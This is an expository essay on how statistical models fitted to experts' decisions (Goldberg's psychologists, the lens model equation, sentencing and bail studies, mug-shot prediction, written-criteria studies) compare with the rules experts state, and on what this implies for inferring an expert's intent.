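Some results for experts are more encouraging. In research that Newell and Shanks review, flight instructors described their policies in structured interviews, and for 12 of the 19, the described policy predicted their judgements better than weights fitted to those judgements. With so few instructors, this suggests only that the two predicted about equally well, but the rheumatologists' stated weights had predicted much worse than fitted ones. The general practitioners who looked for their own policies among 12 bar charts found their fitted weights within three guesses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

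All these experiments test whether people correctly report what caused their choices, not whether they are committed to the reasons they give. If an experiment showed that the editor favours whichever story she reads last, she would have to correct her account of her past decisions, but she probably wouldn't add "read last" to her guide. She would more likely shuffle the pile and read it again. The interviewers who showed shoppers the stockings could have tested for commitment by telling each shopper that the four pairs were identical and asking whether she still wanted the one on the right.

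## Comparisons of experts with statistical models of their own judgements

An editor whose picks depend on the order of the pile could hand the job to a formula fitted to her past decisions, since a formula gives the same story the same score wherever it lies. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. They fit a model to an expert's decisions, using no information about how those decisions turned out, and then let the model decide new cases. (Statisticians use the word for an unrelated way of resampling data.)

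Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explained how a model built only from an expert's decisions might be more accurate than the expert. Boredom, fatigue and distraction lead her to judge identical cases differently, and this variation can only make her less accurate. The model removes this variation, but it also leaves out whatever she knows that its weights can't express, so only a trial can show which of the two is more accurate.

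The result is relevant to intent as well as accuracy. If an expert departs from her usual pattern because she has noticed something, removing the departures should make her decisions worse. If her decisions improve, the departures mostly did not serve her aim, and she has little reason to defend them if she wants to be right.

### Twenty-nine psychologists and their models

Goldberg used judgements collected by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, which the psychologists did not see. To model each psychologist, Goldberg regressed their ratings on 11 scores from the test and used the predicted ratings as the model's judgements.

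On average, the psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and their models' ratings had a correlation of 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 did better than the psychologist they modelled. The gain was small, but when Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72 per cent of the comparisons. The task should have favoured people, because the psychologists believed that the profiles had to be read as patterns, which a formula that only adds up scores would miss.

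Goldberg also describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge combinations of size, shape and colour by a non-additive rule. By the end, one person's judgements correlated 0.84 with the right answers. An additive model of his judgements reached 0.89, even though it had the wrong form for the task.

Two other methods beat the typical psychologist's model. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings reached 0.35, and modelling that average did not improve it, because averaging had already removed much of the scatter. A formula developed from known diagnoses, which adds three test scores and subtracts two others, reached 0.44. Modelling the outcomes is therefore better for anyone who has good records of them and cares only about accuracy. Goldberg proposed modelling the expert for when such records are missing.

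### The lens model equation

The lens model equation, from the 1960s, shows when a statistical model of an expert's judgements will predict outcomes more accurately than the expert. It takes its name from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", in which a person sees the world through imperfect cues. A researcher uses the same cues to fit one formula to the outcomes and another to the expert's judgements.

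| Symbol | Meaning | Average in Goldberg's study |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Achievement: correlation of the judgements with the outcomes | 0.28 |
| Rₑ | Predictability: correlation of the outcomes with the formula fitted to them | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | Consistency: correlation of the judgements with the formula fitted to them | 0.77 |
| G | Matching: correlation between the predictions of the two formulas | 0.68 |
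| C | Correlation between the residuals, the parts that each formula fails to predict | 0.08 |

To derive the equation, rescale the outcomes and the judgements so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is then the average of their product. Each outcome is a prediction plus a residual, Ŷₑ + Eₑ, and each judgement is likewise Ŷₛ + Eₛ, so

rₐ = average of (Ŷₑ + Eₑ)(Ŷₛ + Eₛ).

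Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. The two that pair one formula's predictions with the other's residuals are zero, because regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every cue, and so with any weighted sum of cues. Each of the other two terms equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The predictions have standard deviations of Rₑ and Rₛ, and the residuals have √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²). Therefore

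rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

If the model replaces the expert, her residuals disappear and the second term goes with them. The model also applies her policy with perfect consistency, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the model's correlation with the outcomes is simply G × Rₑ. The gain from bootstrapping is the difference:

gain = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

With Goldberg's averages, the model's correlation is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.313. Multiplying by the psychologist's consistency of 0.77 gives 0.241, so inconsistency lowers her correlation by 0.072. The second term adds back 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046 for knowledge that the model lacks, so the model's correlation is 0.026 higher than hers. Goldberg reports 0.028, a slight difference that arises because he averaged over 29 people and rounded.

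Rₛ measures how far an expert's individual choices scatter around the best linear version of her own policy. C measures whether that scatter is related to the truth. A positive C means that when a psychologist rated a patient as more psychotic than her own formula predicted, the patient was also more likely to be psychotic than the best formula predicted. Tacit skill would make C positive, whereas pure noise would leave it near zero. In one of Goldberg's seven samples, the psychologists clearly beat their models, and their average C of 0.19 was the highest of the seven.

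C can also be positive because the expert has used a fact the researchers did not list. Goldberg's psychologists saw only the profiles, so their small advantage probably came from how they combined the scores.

### Results from other tasks

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) pooled lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgements. (The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks.) On average, people's judgements correlated 0.55 with the outcomes, compared with 0.64 for models of those judgements. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' figure from the lens model equation, and they acknowledge that only new cases can properly test a model.

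Experts gained much less from bootstrapping than novices did, an average of 0.01 across 27 tasks compared with 0.11 across 200. The two groups were about equally consistent, but C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. At face value, the experts' departures from their own formulas reflected enough knowledge to offset nearly all of their inconsistency.

That contrast between novices and experts is probably somewhat overstated. Many laboratory papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases, which probably lowered the novices' average more than the experts'. C was also higher in tasks where people had to find or infer the cues (0.13, compared with 0.03 where researchers supplied them), which suggests that people were using information missing from the models. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) examined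 35 studies of realistic tasks without feedback and found no clear evidence that the gain from bootstrapping depends on expertise.

Their list of results also includes some cases where the model did worse than the expert. Sixteen insurance managers who predicted which salesmen would succeed beat their models by 0.08. Ten clinicians who estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests beat theirs by 0.14 and 0.17, and five students given the same task beat theirs by 0.19. By the lens model equation, a model can lose to its expert only if C is positive, which could reflect tacit skill. But clinical experience can't explain the students' result, and with only 30 cases and ten cues, the estimates are unreliable.

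Measurement error biases the averages in the other direction. According to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, studies that do not correct for it underestimate the success of bootstrapping.

### Do the expert's own weights matter?

Any formula is consistent, including one whose weights have nothing to do with the expert. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear models with random weights also beat real judges, once each cue was coded to match the direction of its relationship with the outcome. A 1974 review by Dawes and Bernard Corrigan again found that random weights did better than people, and that equal weights were a good default. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain from bootstrapping at 0.06 in one study from that review, in which 41 psychology students forecast the grades of graduate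 students, and at 0.17 in an earlier study with 98 students.

These results limit what we can conclude from Goldberg's experiment. His psychologists would have done slightly better if they had applied their own policies consistently, but their fitted weights weren't necessarily wise, since arbitrary weights might have done as well. A model can also be accurate without capturing what the expert was trying to do.

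*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* calls a linear model "improper" if its weights are chosen by some method other than finding the best ones, such as setting them all equal. A model that uses an expert's stated weights is improper in this sense but might still predict outcomes well. Studies that directly compare how well stated weights and weights fitted to the expert's judgements predict outcomes are hard to find. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes the closest evidence, which comes from a study of salaries at Bowling Green State University. Forty professors assigned salaries to written profiles of colleagues and also stated how much each factor should count. For all 40, the fitted weights predicted the salaries they assigned to new profiles better than the stated weights did. The researchers never published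 this comparison, and it tests which weights better predict the professors' decisions, not which salaries were right.

Using stated rather than fitted weights may often make little difference to how accurately a formula predicts outcomes. The Plymouth doctors claimed to give family history far more weight than they did. Yet scores from a formula based on their average stated weights correlate at about 0.87 with scores from one based on their average fitted weights. This calculation uses the six cues from cholesterol to family history and treats them as uncorrelated and on a common scale. Two formulas that rank patients so similarly will often predict heart disease about equally well, though this is not guaranteed.

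Choosing the right cues may matter more than weighting them precisely. Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, describes trainee family doctors who were sending 90 per cent of patients with suspected heart attacks to a coronary care unit. Researchers planned to give them a card with a formula based on seven findings. After the doctors heard about the cards, but before they received them, their decisions became about as good as the formula's. They stayed that good after the researchers took the cards away. Luchins thinks the doctors had learned which findings to look for.

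Some experts identify the relevant features of a case but combine them badly. In a study by Hillel Einhorn that Luchins also describes, pathologists coded the features of biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to survival using the same features did predict it. Bootstrapping couldn't help, because a consistent version of the pathologists' ratings would still combine the features badly. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain from bootstrapping at −0.01.

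### Whose noise?

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the word "noise" more widely, for any unwanted variability in judgements. They divide the variation from experts' individual responses to cases into occasion noise and stable pattern noise. An expert shows occasion noise when she decides the same case differently on two days, and stable pattern noise when she always treats a certain kind of case more harshly than her colleagues do.

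Doherty and colleagues object to calling the stable part noise. They regard it as the expert's judgement policy, which reflects her goals, values, training and experience, and a difference between two policies may be an honest difference of opinion. Their own work shows why an organisation might still want to remove such differences. The American agency that fines trucking companies found that its investigators imposed different fines for identical violations, so it had good reason to want them all to follow one policy.

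Someone standing in for one investigator has a different task, in which only her occasion noise is a hindrance. If she is always severe about worn brakes, that severity is part of the policy he is supposed to carry out, and replacing it with the office average would mean following her colleagues instead.

Doherty and colleagues suggest estimating an expert's occasion noise by 1 − Rₛ², the share of variance in her judgements that a regression model leaves unexplained. That figure will be too high if her policy is complicated, because it also includes variation due to skill and exceptions that the model doesn't capture. Showing her the same case twice is a better way to measure the noise.

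### The broken leg

Luchins, who defends clinical expertise, retells an argument associated with Meehl. A formula gives a horse an excellent chance of winning today's race, but a regular at the track knows that it broke its leg this morning. Suppose she says that she always backs the horse with the best recent form, and her past bets fit that rule. Her refusal to back this horse departs from both her stated rule and the policy fitted to her past bets. She had never thought to state an exception for lame horses, but she would explain her refusal as soon as anyone asked, and nobody would think that she had changed her mind about form.

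A model of her past bets would override this unstated exception, because no horse in her records had a broken leg and the regression could not give that fact a weight. An editor's formula would have the same fault if it accepted a story copied word for word from another magazine.

Such exceptions can matter even when C is low. If one horse in 500 is lame, knowing about it hardly changes a correlation across all 500, but it determines the right judgement about that horse. Goldberg's average C of 0.08 gives an assistant some reason to discount an expert's ordinary departures from her policy, but much less reason to discount a departure that she can explain by a fact outside the model.

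Experts may also think a case is an exception, like a horse with a broken leg, when it isn't. In several of the studies that Meehl reviewed in 1954, the clinicians had information that the formulas lacked, but the formulas still did at least as well. Letting the expert overrule the model whenever she feels that a case is special could therefore restore much of the noise that the model removed. A psychologist's impression that a patient seemed guarded is a much weaker reason for an exception than a broken leg, which stops a horse no matter who notices it. One could check a series of such impressions against what later happened to the patients.

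### When accuracy is evidence of intent

When an expert is trying to get the answer right, a formula fitted to hundreds of her choices can be better evidence of her intent than the individual choices. Each choice reflects both her policy and the state she was in that day, and fitting the formula averages out much of the effect of that state. The formula's judgements are more accurate than hers, though usually only slightly, which supports treating most of her departures from it as something she would not defend.

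Smoothing does not remove bias, because a bias is consistent. Goldberg quotes a warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will also weight it wrongly. If a model of the editor included each writer's address, it would keep her preference for writers from her home town and apply it more consistently than she did.

In other work there is no correct answer to compare with the expert's. Researchers at Bowling Green investigated a claim that the university underpaid women. They had 42 professors assign salaries to profiles that omitted gender, fitted a formula to each professor's assignments, and applied the formulas to 349 members of the faculty. Comparing the results with actual salaries showed a modest degree of sex bias, and the university adjusted some people's pay. It used the formulas, which smoothed out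 inconsistencies in each professor's assignments, as evidence of what the professors thought their colleagues should earn. No later event could have proved those figures accurate.

An expert's sound policy can also look like poor judgement when researchers measure an outcome the expert wasn't aiming for. Einhorn scored his pathologists against months of survival, which may not be what they meant by severity. A model could predict better than the editor which stories learners will finish and still be no closer to her intent, because she would rather challenge her readers.

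## Records of real decisions set against the criteria experts give

When a professor sets an imaginary colleague's salary or a doctor judges a hypothetical patient, the decision has no real consequences. To learn how experts decide when the results matter, researchers have to use records of their work. Court records are good for this because they contain the facts of each case as well as the decision, and the law specifies what judges are supposed to consider.

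### Judges and probation officers in San Diego

In *Analysis of the Sentencing System*, Konecni and Ebbesen (1982) compared several ways of finding out how judges in San Diego County chose sentences. They interviewed eight Superior Court judges, gave judges a questionnaire, had judges rate the importance of various factors, and ran three experiments with simulated cases. Each study produced different results, which reduced the researchers' confidence in all of them and left several versions of the judges' stated rationale.

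The psychologists Ebbesen and Konecni also watched sentencing hearings and coded the court files. A judge could draw on the lawyers' agreements before the plea, the offender's file and probation report, and what people said at the hearing. In *Process of Sentencing Adult Felons* (1981), they examined how a large number of possible predictors varied with the sentence from case to case.

In Konecni and Ebbesen's model, the seriousness of the crime, the offender's record and whether he was in jail or on bail all directly affected the probation officer's recommendation. Only that recommendation directly affected the sentence. They therefore call it a myth that judges decide anything at the sentencing hearing.

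Suppose one of these judges says she bases her sentences on the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record. A regression that omits the officer's recommendation will give both factors large weights, so her account will seem accurate. Adding the recommendation will shrink those weights towards zero and make her account seem wrong, even though both factors do affect her sentences through the officer's recommendation.

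The two regressions would give different predictions if a new officer started recommending lighter sentences for burglary. Whether the judge would want to follow the new officer depends on why she agreed with the old one. She may have trusted him to apply standards that she shared, or she may just have got used to signing what he recommended. Or the old officer may have learned what she usually gave and recommended that, in which case he was following her. Old files in which the two nearly always agree can't show which of these is true.

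The same researchers extend the claim to bail and plea bargaining in *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System* (Ebbesen and Konecni, 1985). They say a wide range of evidence suggests that the policies decision makers believe they follow differ from the ones that guide their decisions, and that the real policies are often simple. But they add that decision makers still often assign outcomes to defendants in a reasonable manner.

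### A short list of questions about bail

For *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, Ebbesen and Konecni (1975) gave felony judges invented bail cases. The defendant's ties to the area and whether he had a criminal record seemed to influence the judges most. Both are reasonable to consider. A man with a home and a job nearby, for example, has less reason to run away.

In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), the psychologist Mandeep Dhami reported different results from real hearings in two London courts. She compared two models of the magistrates' decisions. One weighed all the available facts and added them up, much as magistrates are supposed to. The other, called a matching heuristic, checked a few facts in order and stopped at the first that pointed to a restrictive decision.

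For one of the courts, the heuristic checked whether the prosecution had opposed bail or requested conditions, then whether an earlier court had refused bail or imposed conditions, then whether the police had. If any of them had, it predicted that the magistrates would be restrictive too. Otherwise, it predicted unconditional bail. This simple model predicted the decisions better than the one that used all the available information.

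None of the three questions is directly about the defendant. A magistrate who believes she looks at each defendant afresh would probably not want a program that agreed with the prosecutor on her behalf, however often it matched her past decisions. Still, the heuristic's success doesn't prove that the magistrates asked these questions. Prosecutors are more likely to oppose bail when the charge is serious, so a magistrate who thought hard about the charge could often reach the same answer as one who deferred to the prosecutor.

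### Faces in the jail records

Dhami and the San Diego researchers tested influences that someone had thought to write down. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a model on photographs without deciding beforehand which features might matter.

Two economists studied pretrial hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge there decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision is supposed to depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be rearrested. The economists' usable records covered 51,751 arrests from 2017 to early 2020, and judges jailed the defendant in a little under a quarter of them.

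One of their models used facts such as the charge and the defendant's past convictions. Another used only the pixels of the mug shot. They also combined the two. They scored each model by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen defendant whom a judge jailed a higher probability of jail than a randomly chosen defendant whom a judge released. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

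The combined model scored 0.780, and the mug shot alone scored 0.625. Measured from the level of guessing, the face therefore supplied

(0.625 − 0.5) ÷ (0.780 − 0.5) = 45 per cent

of what anyone could predict about the judges' decisions from these data. A different measure of accuracy puts it at 27 per cent. When the economists ranked defendants by the mug-shot prediction, the detention rates of the top and bottom quarters differed by 20.4 percentage points. Between people arrested for violent and for non-violent crimes, the difference was only 4.8 points.

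Age, sex, race, skin tone and features that psychologists already knew about, such as how trustworthy a face looks, accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the model's predictions. To find out what else mattered, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated artificial faces and gradually altered them to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. People recruited online looked at pairs of these faces, learned to pick the one with the higher prediction nearly 70 per cent of the time, and then described the difference. Many mentioned grooming. When the researchers repeated the exercise with grooming held constant, people mentioned how wide or heavy the face was.

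Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. When defendants were ranked by each feature, detention rates in the top and bottom quarters differed by 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 points for heaviness. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known that either feature was associated with judges' decisions.

No judge would list a round face among the grounds for release. Judges could still be using faces skilfully, as the nurses used the look of a sick baby, if untidy defendants really are more likely to reoffend. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this against rearrests. From an estimate of how strongly judges respond to risk, they calculated that the mug-shot prediction would have to predict rearrest with a regression coefficient of 1.14 to justify the judges' response to faces. Among released defendants, the coefficient was 0.61, a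 little over half of that.

Nobody can observe whether the jailed defendants would have been rearrested if released, so the relationship between faces and rearrest might be stronger among them. To justify the judges' response to faces, it would have to be nearly five times as strong as among the people released, which the economists consider implausible. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, since police may react to faces too. The economists tentatively conclude that the judges' response reflects error.

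Whether appearance itself swayed the judges is less certain. Judges also hear from lawyers, police and sometimes relatives, and may have responded to something they heard that was correlated with a dishevelled look. The two features did not seem to be just proxies for drug use, mental illness or poverty. In a separate experiment, people playing the part of a judge were also more likely to jail defendants whose faces the researchers had randomly altered to look less groomed or less heavy, though the participants were not real judges.

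Someone who models a judge from the judge's choices could exclude most of this influence by leaving out the photographs, just as they could leave writers' addresses out of a model of the editor. But the photographs might also let the model copy a real skill that the judge could not describe, so simply using more or less data won't avoid the problem.

The judge's reaction to the finding would help show whether she intended the influence. If she says she never meant to jail anyone for untidy hair, the influence is a bias. She might instead say that a man who can't tidy himself up for court probably won't turn up for trial, which the builder could test against the record of missed hearings.

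### How much of a choice can anyone put into words?

The people who looked at the artificial faces could name a pattern in the judges' decisions that professionals had not noticed. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of the pattern in real decisions anyone could name. They used 2.8 million texts from coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour, and 317 million judgements of those texts that people had already made for their own reasons. In 42 tasks, a model had to predict such things as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many readers voted for a joke.

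For each task, they built three kinds of model:

- One used only computer programs that check a text, for instance by testing whether a change to some software breaks anything that used to work.
- Another added criteria in plain English. A language model read each text and scored it on points such as whether the tension in a story keeps the reader going.
- The last, which they call the full model, was a language model trained directly on the texts and the decisions, with the criterion scores available to it as well.

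If the full model predicts better than the written criteria, its training has picked up something in the texts that the criteria missed. The share that the criteria capture is

(AUC of the criteria model − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of the full model − 0.5).

On a forum where people write stories in response to prompts, the criteria model scored 0.665 at predicting readers' votes and the full model scored 0.792. The criteria model's margin above 0.5 was therefore 57 per cent of the full model's (0.165 ÷ 0.292).

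That figure is meaningful only if the full model has not learned irrelevant clues and the list of criteria is nearly complete. Spangher and colleagues spent much of their effort on these two conditions.

They looked for spurious features, which predict the decision without bearing on the quality of the text. Some come from outside the text, such as the time of day at which somebody posted a story. Others are linked to the decision only through a third factor. Horror prompts, for example, might attract both first-person stories and more votes, which would make first-person writing look like a merit. To check their tests, the researchers planted fake features, such as a footnote mark added to 55 per cent of the successful jokes and 15 per cent of the others, and the tests detected all of them. They then removed the spurious features from the texts, compared only texts that shared them, or subtracted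 their effect from the scores. On the story forum, this lowered the full model's AUC by about 0.05.

The final step of this procedure depends on an opinion about what ought to count, because the researchers asked a language model whether each suspect feature reflected the quality of the work or only its context. For many purposes, a careful analyst controls for length, but the editor of the learners' magazine made length one of the three rules in her guide. Comparing only stories of equal length would remove part of her policy before the analyst began to measure it. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that such controls change what a model predicts.

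To estimate what the criteria had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If a naturalist's last night of trapping brings in mostly moths that she has caught before, few species probably remain to be found. Here the traps were four algorithms that propose criteria in rounds. Let G be the improvement in AUC from the last round, and μ the proportion of that round's proposals that were new. The estimate of the value still undiscovered is

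G × μ ÷ (1 − μ).

The estimated gain from further searching is the total that all future rounds would add if each added μ times as much as the round before, where μ is the share of the last round's proposals that were new. If the last round raised the AUC by 0.004 and a quarter of its proposals were new, further searching should add about 0.0013. On the story forum, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that it would level off at 0.668, far below the full model's AUC.

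The formula relies on the search finding the most valuable criteria early. The researchers stopped earlier searches partway through and compared the estimates with what the searches went on to find. The estimate held in all 30 comparisons, though the search could still have missed a rare criterion of great value. More flexible ways of combining the criteria made no difference, so configural judgement doesn't seem to explain the gaps.

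### Which choices fit in words

Written criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law. In humour, fiction and academic peer review, they captured between 61 and 85 per cent. Single tasks varied more than whole fields, and in some coding tasks the criteria missed 28 per cent.

Criteria such as misdirection followed by a reveal captured about 85 per cent of what anyone could predict about votes for jokes on one large forum, although Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Programs did badly with humour, which suggests that the features of a good joke are fairly easy to describe but hard to check mechanically. Also surprisingly, programs that checked whether an answer was correct hardly predicted which answers people accepted on a mathematics site. Written criteria, such as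 a brief, clear argument with no gaps, did better.

The criteria also captured most where experts had picked the best works from a pool and least where a crowd had voted. For academic papers, they captured 64 per cent of what was predictable about prizes, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations. The contrast was much larger in fiction, where there was no gap for lists of the best stories, compared with the 57 per cent for readers' votes on the forum.

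One possible reason is that a small jury has to agree on a winner and therefore discuss its reasons, while people who vote for stories online don't have to explain their votes. The researchers point instead to Collins's idea that large groups hold some knowledge collectively. Under either explanation, an editor who picks eight stories for an issue works more like a jury than a crowd, so her assistant has some reason to hope that most of the pattern in her choices could be written down.

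No expert in any of these fields wrote a rubric for the study, so the results don't show that experts could write down their criteria themselves. The algorithms looked for criteria that fitted the decisions, drawing partly on 53,413 that people had published in rubrics, professional guides and community rules. The estimate of undiscovered criteria covers what more searching of this kind would find, so someone with inside knowledge of a field might still supply a better list. The shares therefore measure how much of a pattern of choices can be put into words once somebody has studied the choices. The Plymouth doctors' answers suggest that choices could agree much less closely with the rules that experts state without such help.

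### Choosing between two papers

A gap in AUC is hard to picture, so Spangher and colleagues also had the full model and the model that used written criteria each pick a winner from the same group of texts, such as the answers to one question. When the picks differed, the researchers counted how often each one matched people's actual choice.

| What the models had to pick | Full model's lead in picking the actual winner (percentage points) | Odds in favour of the full model when the two disagreed |
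|---|---|---|
| Papers with more citations | 17.1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Papers that a conference accepted | 10.9 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Accepted answers on a mathematics site | 6.7 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Papers that a conference put in the spotlight | 6.5 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Stories with more votes | 6.1 | 1.5 to 1 |

The full model picked the winner more often in 13 of the 16 tasks that allowed this comparison. The most striking result was for citations, where the full model was right in about 81% of the disagreements in which only one model was right.

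Citations are also the choice least likely to express a considered opinion of a paper, because researchers cite papers they admire, papers they want to refute and papers everyone else cites. Spangher and colleagues say that citation counts measure attention. They controlled for topic, venue, year and dozens of other things, but a model that predicts attention well can still be poor at predicting which papers a careful reader would call good.

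The full model's advantage can also come from weighting named criteria differently. In another test, the two models ranked 22 stories about a necromancer, some of them generated by language models. The criteria model ranked first a scene between a master and an apprentice that had full marks on every criterion for escalation and payoff and zero on both criteria for voice. The full model ranked first a first-person account with the opposite scores. Voice was on the written list, so the models differed mainly in how much weight they gave it. Nobody recorded which story people preferred. The case resembles that of the doctors who could name the right risk factors but inaccurately described how much weight they gave each one.

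Two annotators also looked at texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a novel idea. They could usually name these qualities but found it hard to describe them further.

Spangher and colleagues argue for tacit knowledge by elimination, so they don't treat the gaps as proof of it. They ruled out several other explanations, such as badly worded criteria or a language model too weak to apply them, but they have not shown that anyone holds what the criteria leave out as personal knowledge. They also have not generally separated unstated preferences that a field shares from differences between its members, because only the peer-review data identify what individual raters chose.

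This last limitation matters most to someone who is standing in for one expert. The decisions come from whole fields, so the models describe what reviewers, voters or editors tend to choose as a group. Suppose half the editors in a field insist on a strong plot and the other half on a distinctive voice. Each editor could state her own rule perfectly, yet a single list of criteria for all of them might predict their choices badly. Separate criteria models for recognisable subfields in eight tasks didn't close the gaps, but people in the same subfield can also disagree. A field could have a gap of 40 per cent while a particular editor in it has a much smaller one, or none.

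### Nine evaluators and their own criteria

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, used the criteria that individual experts had stated. Nine evaluators, three of them language technology researchers and six from the IT industry, had scored patent-based business proposals separately on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, how they scored each quality, and the reasons for their scores on certain example proposals.

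The researchers tried to make a language model reproduce each evaluator's scores. For the comparison involving stated rationale, they used model editing, which changes a small part of a trained model and which other researchers have mostly used to correct facts. They started with a few examples the evaluator had scored and a description of the evaluator's background, then added the stated criteria. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the evaluator's score exactly.

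Adding the criteria lowered average accuracy from about 29 to 26 per cent. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine evaluators, rose for one and stayed the same for the other. Adding the evaluators' explanations of particular scores lowered the average to about 24 per cent. If the criteria had no effect, at least seven falls among eight changes would happen by chance about one time in 28. But most of the falls were under five points, and one evaluator, whose accuracy dropped by 13 points, accounts for nearly half of the total decline.

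Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts' scoring depended partly on tacit knowledge that their criteria left out. That would explain why the criteria failed to help. It explains less clearly why they did harm, since even an incomplete description of someone's standards should help a reader who understands it.

The poor results may be due to the language model rather than the experts' stated criteria. All the tests used one model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a technique made for a different purpose. For innovativeness, average accuracy across the experts was 4.1 per cent. On any scale with fewer than about 24 points, picking scores at random would do better. A model that scores so far below chance is probably using the scale differently from the experts, perhaps by being consistently too generous, and a paragraph about what counts as innovative would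 not correct that. A capable human assistant given the same paragraph might have done well.

Timing is another problem, because the evaluators described their criteria after they had finished scoring. Some may have been trying to make sense of scores whose reasons they had forgotten, and others may have changed their standards in the meantime. About three months after the first round, the researchers asked evaluators to score some of the proposals again. Only 37.5 per cent of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5 per cent rose by one point and 25 per cent fell by one. All three figures are exact multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the set of repeated scores was small.

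If the 37.5 per cent figure is roughly right, even a perfect copy of an evaluator's first scores would match only about that share of her second scores. The best method for each evaluator matched between about 23 and 46 per cent of her original scores. Because scores change so much from one occasion to the next, a model is unlikely to match many more of them exactly, whatever information it is given about her criteria.

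The second scores can't show whether the evaluators were wavering or had changed their minds. Since no score moved by more than one point, many of the changes could be noise, with evaluators choosing between two neighbouring scores that seemed equally fair. If an evaluator had adopted new standards, her written criteria should fit her later scores better than her earlier ones. Testing this would take more than a handful of proposals.

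Experts who share the same rules can still reach different decisions. Spangher and colleagues mention research in which food-safety inspectors applied one written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules did not. The inspectors presumably all intended to follow the code, but needed one another's help to work out what it required in a particular kitchen.

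### Why the better predictor may not be the better guide

Models derived from experts' choices usually score higher than models built from their stated rules, but researchers score both by how well they predict choices. Anyone who uses these scores to decide whether choices or stated rules better reflect what an expert wants is already assuming that the choices are right.

A hypothetical magistrate decides 100 bail cases. She says she bases her decisions on flight risk, and in 88 cases she does. In the other 12, the defendant's appearance changes her decision, and she would be ashamed to learn this. A model built from her stated rule predicts 88 of her decisions, and a model that also uses photographs of the defendants predicts all 100.

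Her colleague states the same rule and also departs from it twelve times. In each of those cases, a relative had come to court and offered the defendant a room. The colleague has never thought to mention this factor, but he would readily defend it, because a defendant who has a room and a relative watching over him is easier to find. A model based on his stated rule correctly predicts 88 of his 100 decisions, and a model that also records who came to court predicts all 100.

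The two sets of scores are identical, yet a deputy who wants to do what the first magistrate intended should use her stated rule, while a deputy for the second should use the pattern in his choices. More cases wouldn't show which to use, since 10,000 decisions each would only measure the same proportions more precisely. There is also a formal proof that choices alone do not determine a person's aims unless one assumes something about how that person makes mistakes.

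Prediction can still expose a rule that a magistrate never tried to follow, and it picks out the twelve cases that need explaining.

Ludwig and Mullainathan could do more than predict the judges' choices because they also had evidence from outside those choices. The law sets the aim of a pretrial hearing, and rearrests give some indication of how well a decision served that aim. If defendants' faces had predicted rearrest strongly enough, the judges' response to them would have looked more like skill.

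A clerk could test the magistrate by giving her the twelve files again without the photographs, mixed in with others so that she didn't recognise them, and seeing whether she made the same decisions.

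## Experiments that show people a conflict between a rule they accept and their choices

A more direct test would be to show the magistrate the twelve files beside the rule she says she follows, and ask whether she wants to keep the rule or her decisions. Psychologists and economists have run experiments like this since the 1960s, mostly with gambles for small sums of money. Gambles are simpler than bail cases, so researchers can tell for certain whether a set of choices breaks a rule. The rules are axioms, the general requirements that a theory of rational choice places on decisions.

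### Savage's axiom

Suppose a woman chooses a certain $10 over an 80 per cent chance of $13.50. She then chooses a 20 per cent chance of $13.50 over a 25 per cent chance of $10. Many people choose this way. Giving up a certain $10 feels like a sacrifice, whereas chances of 25 and 20 per cent feel much the same.

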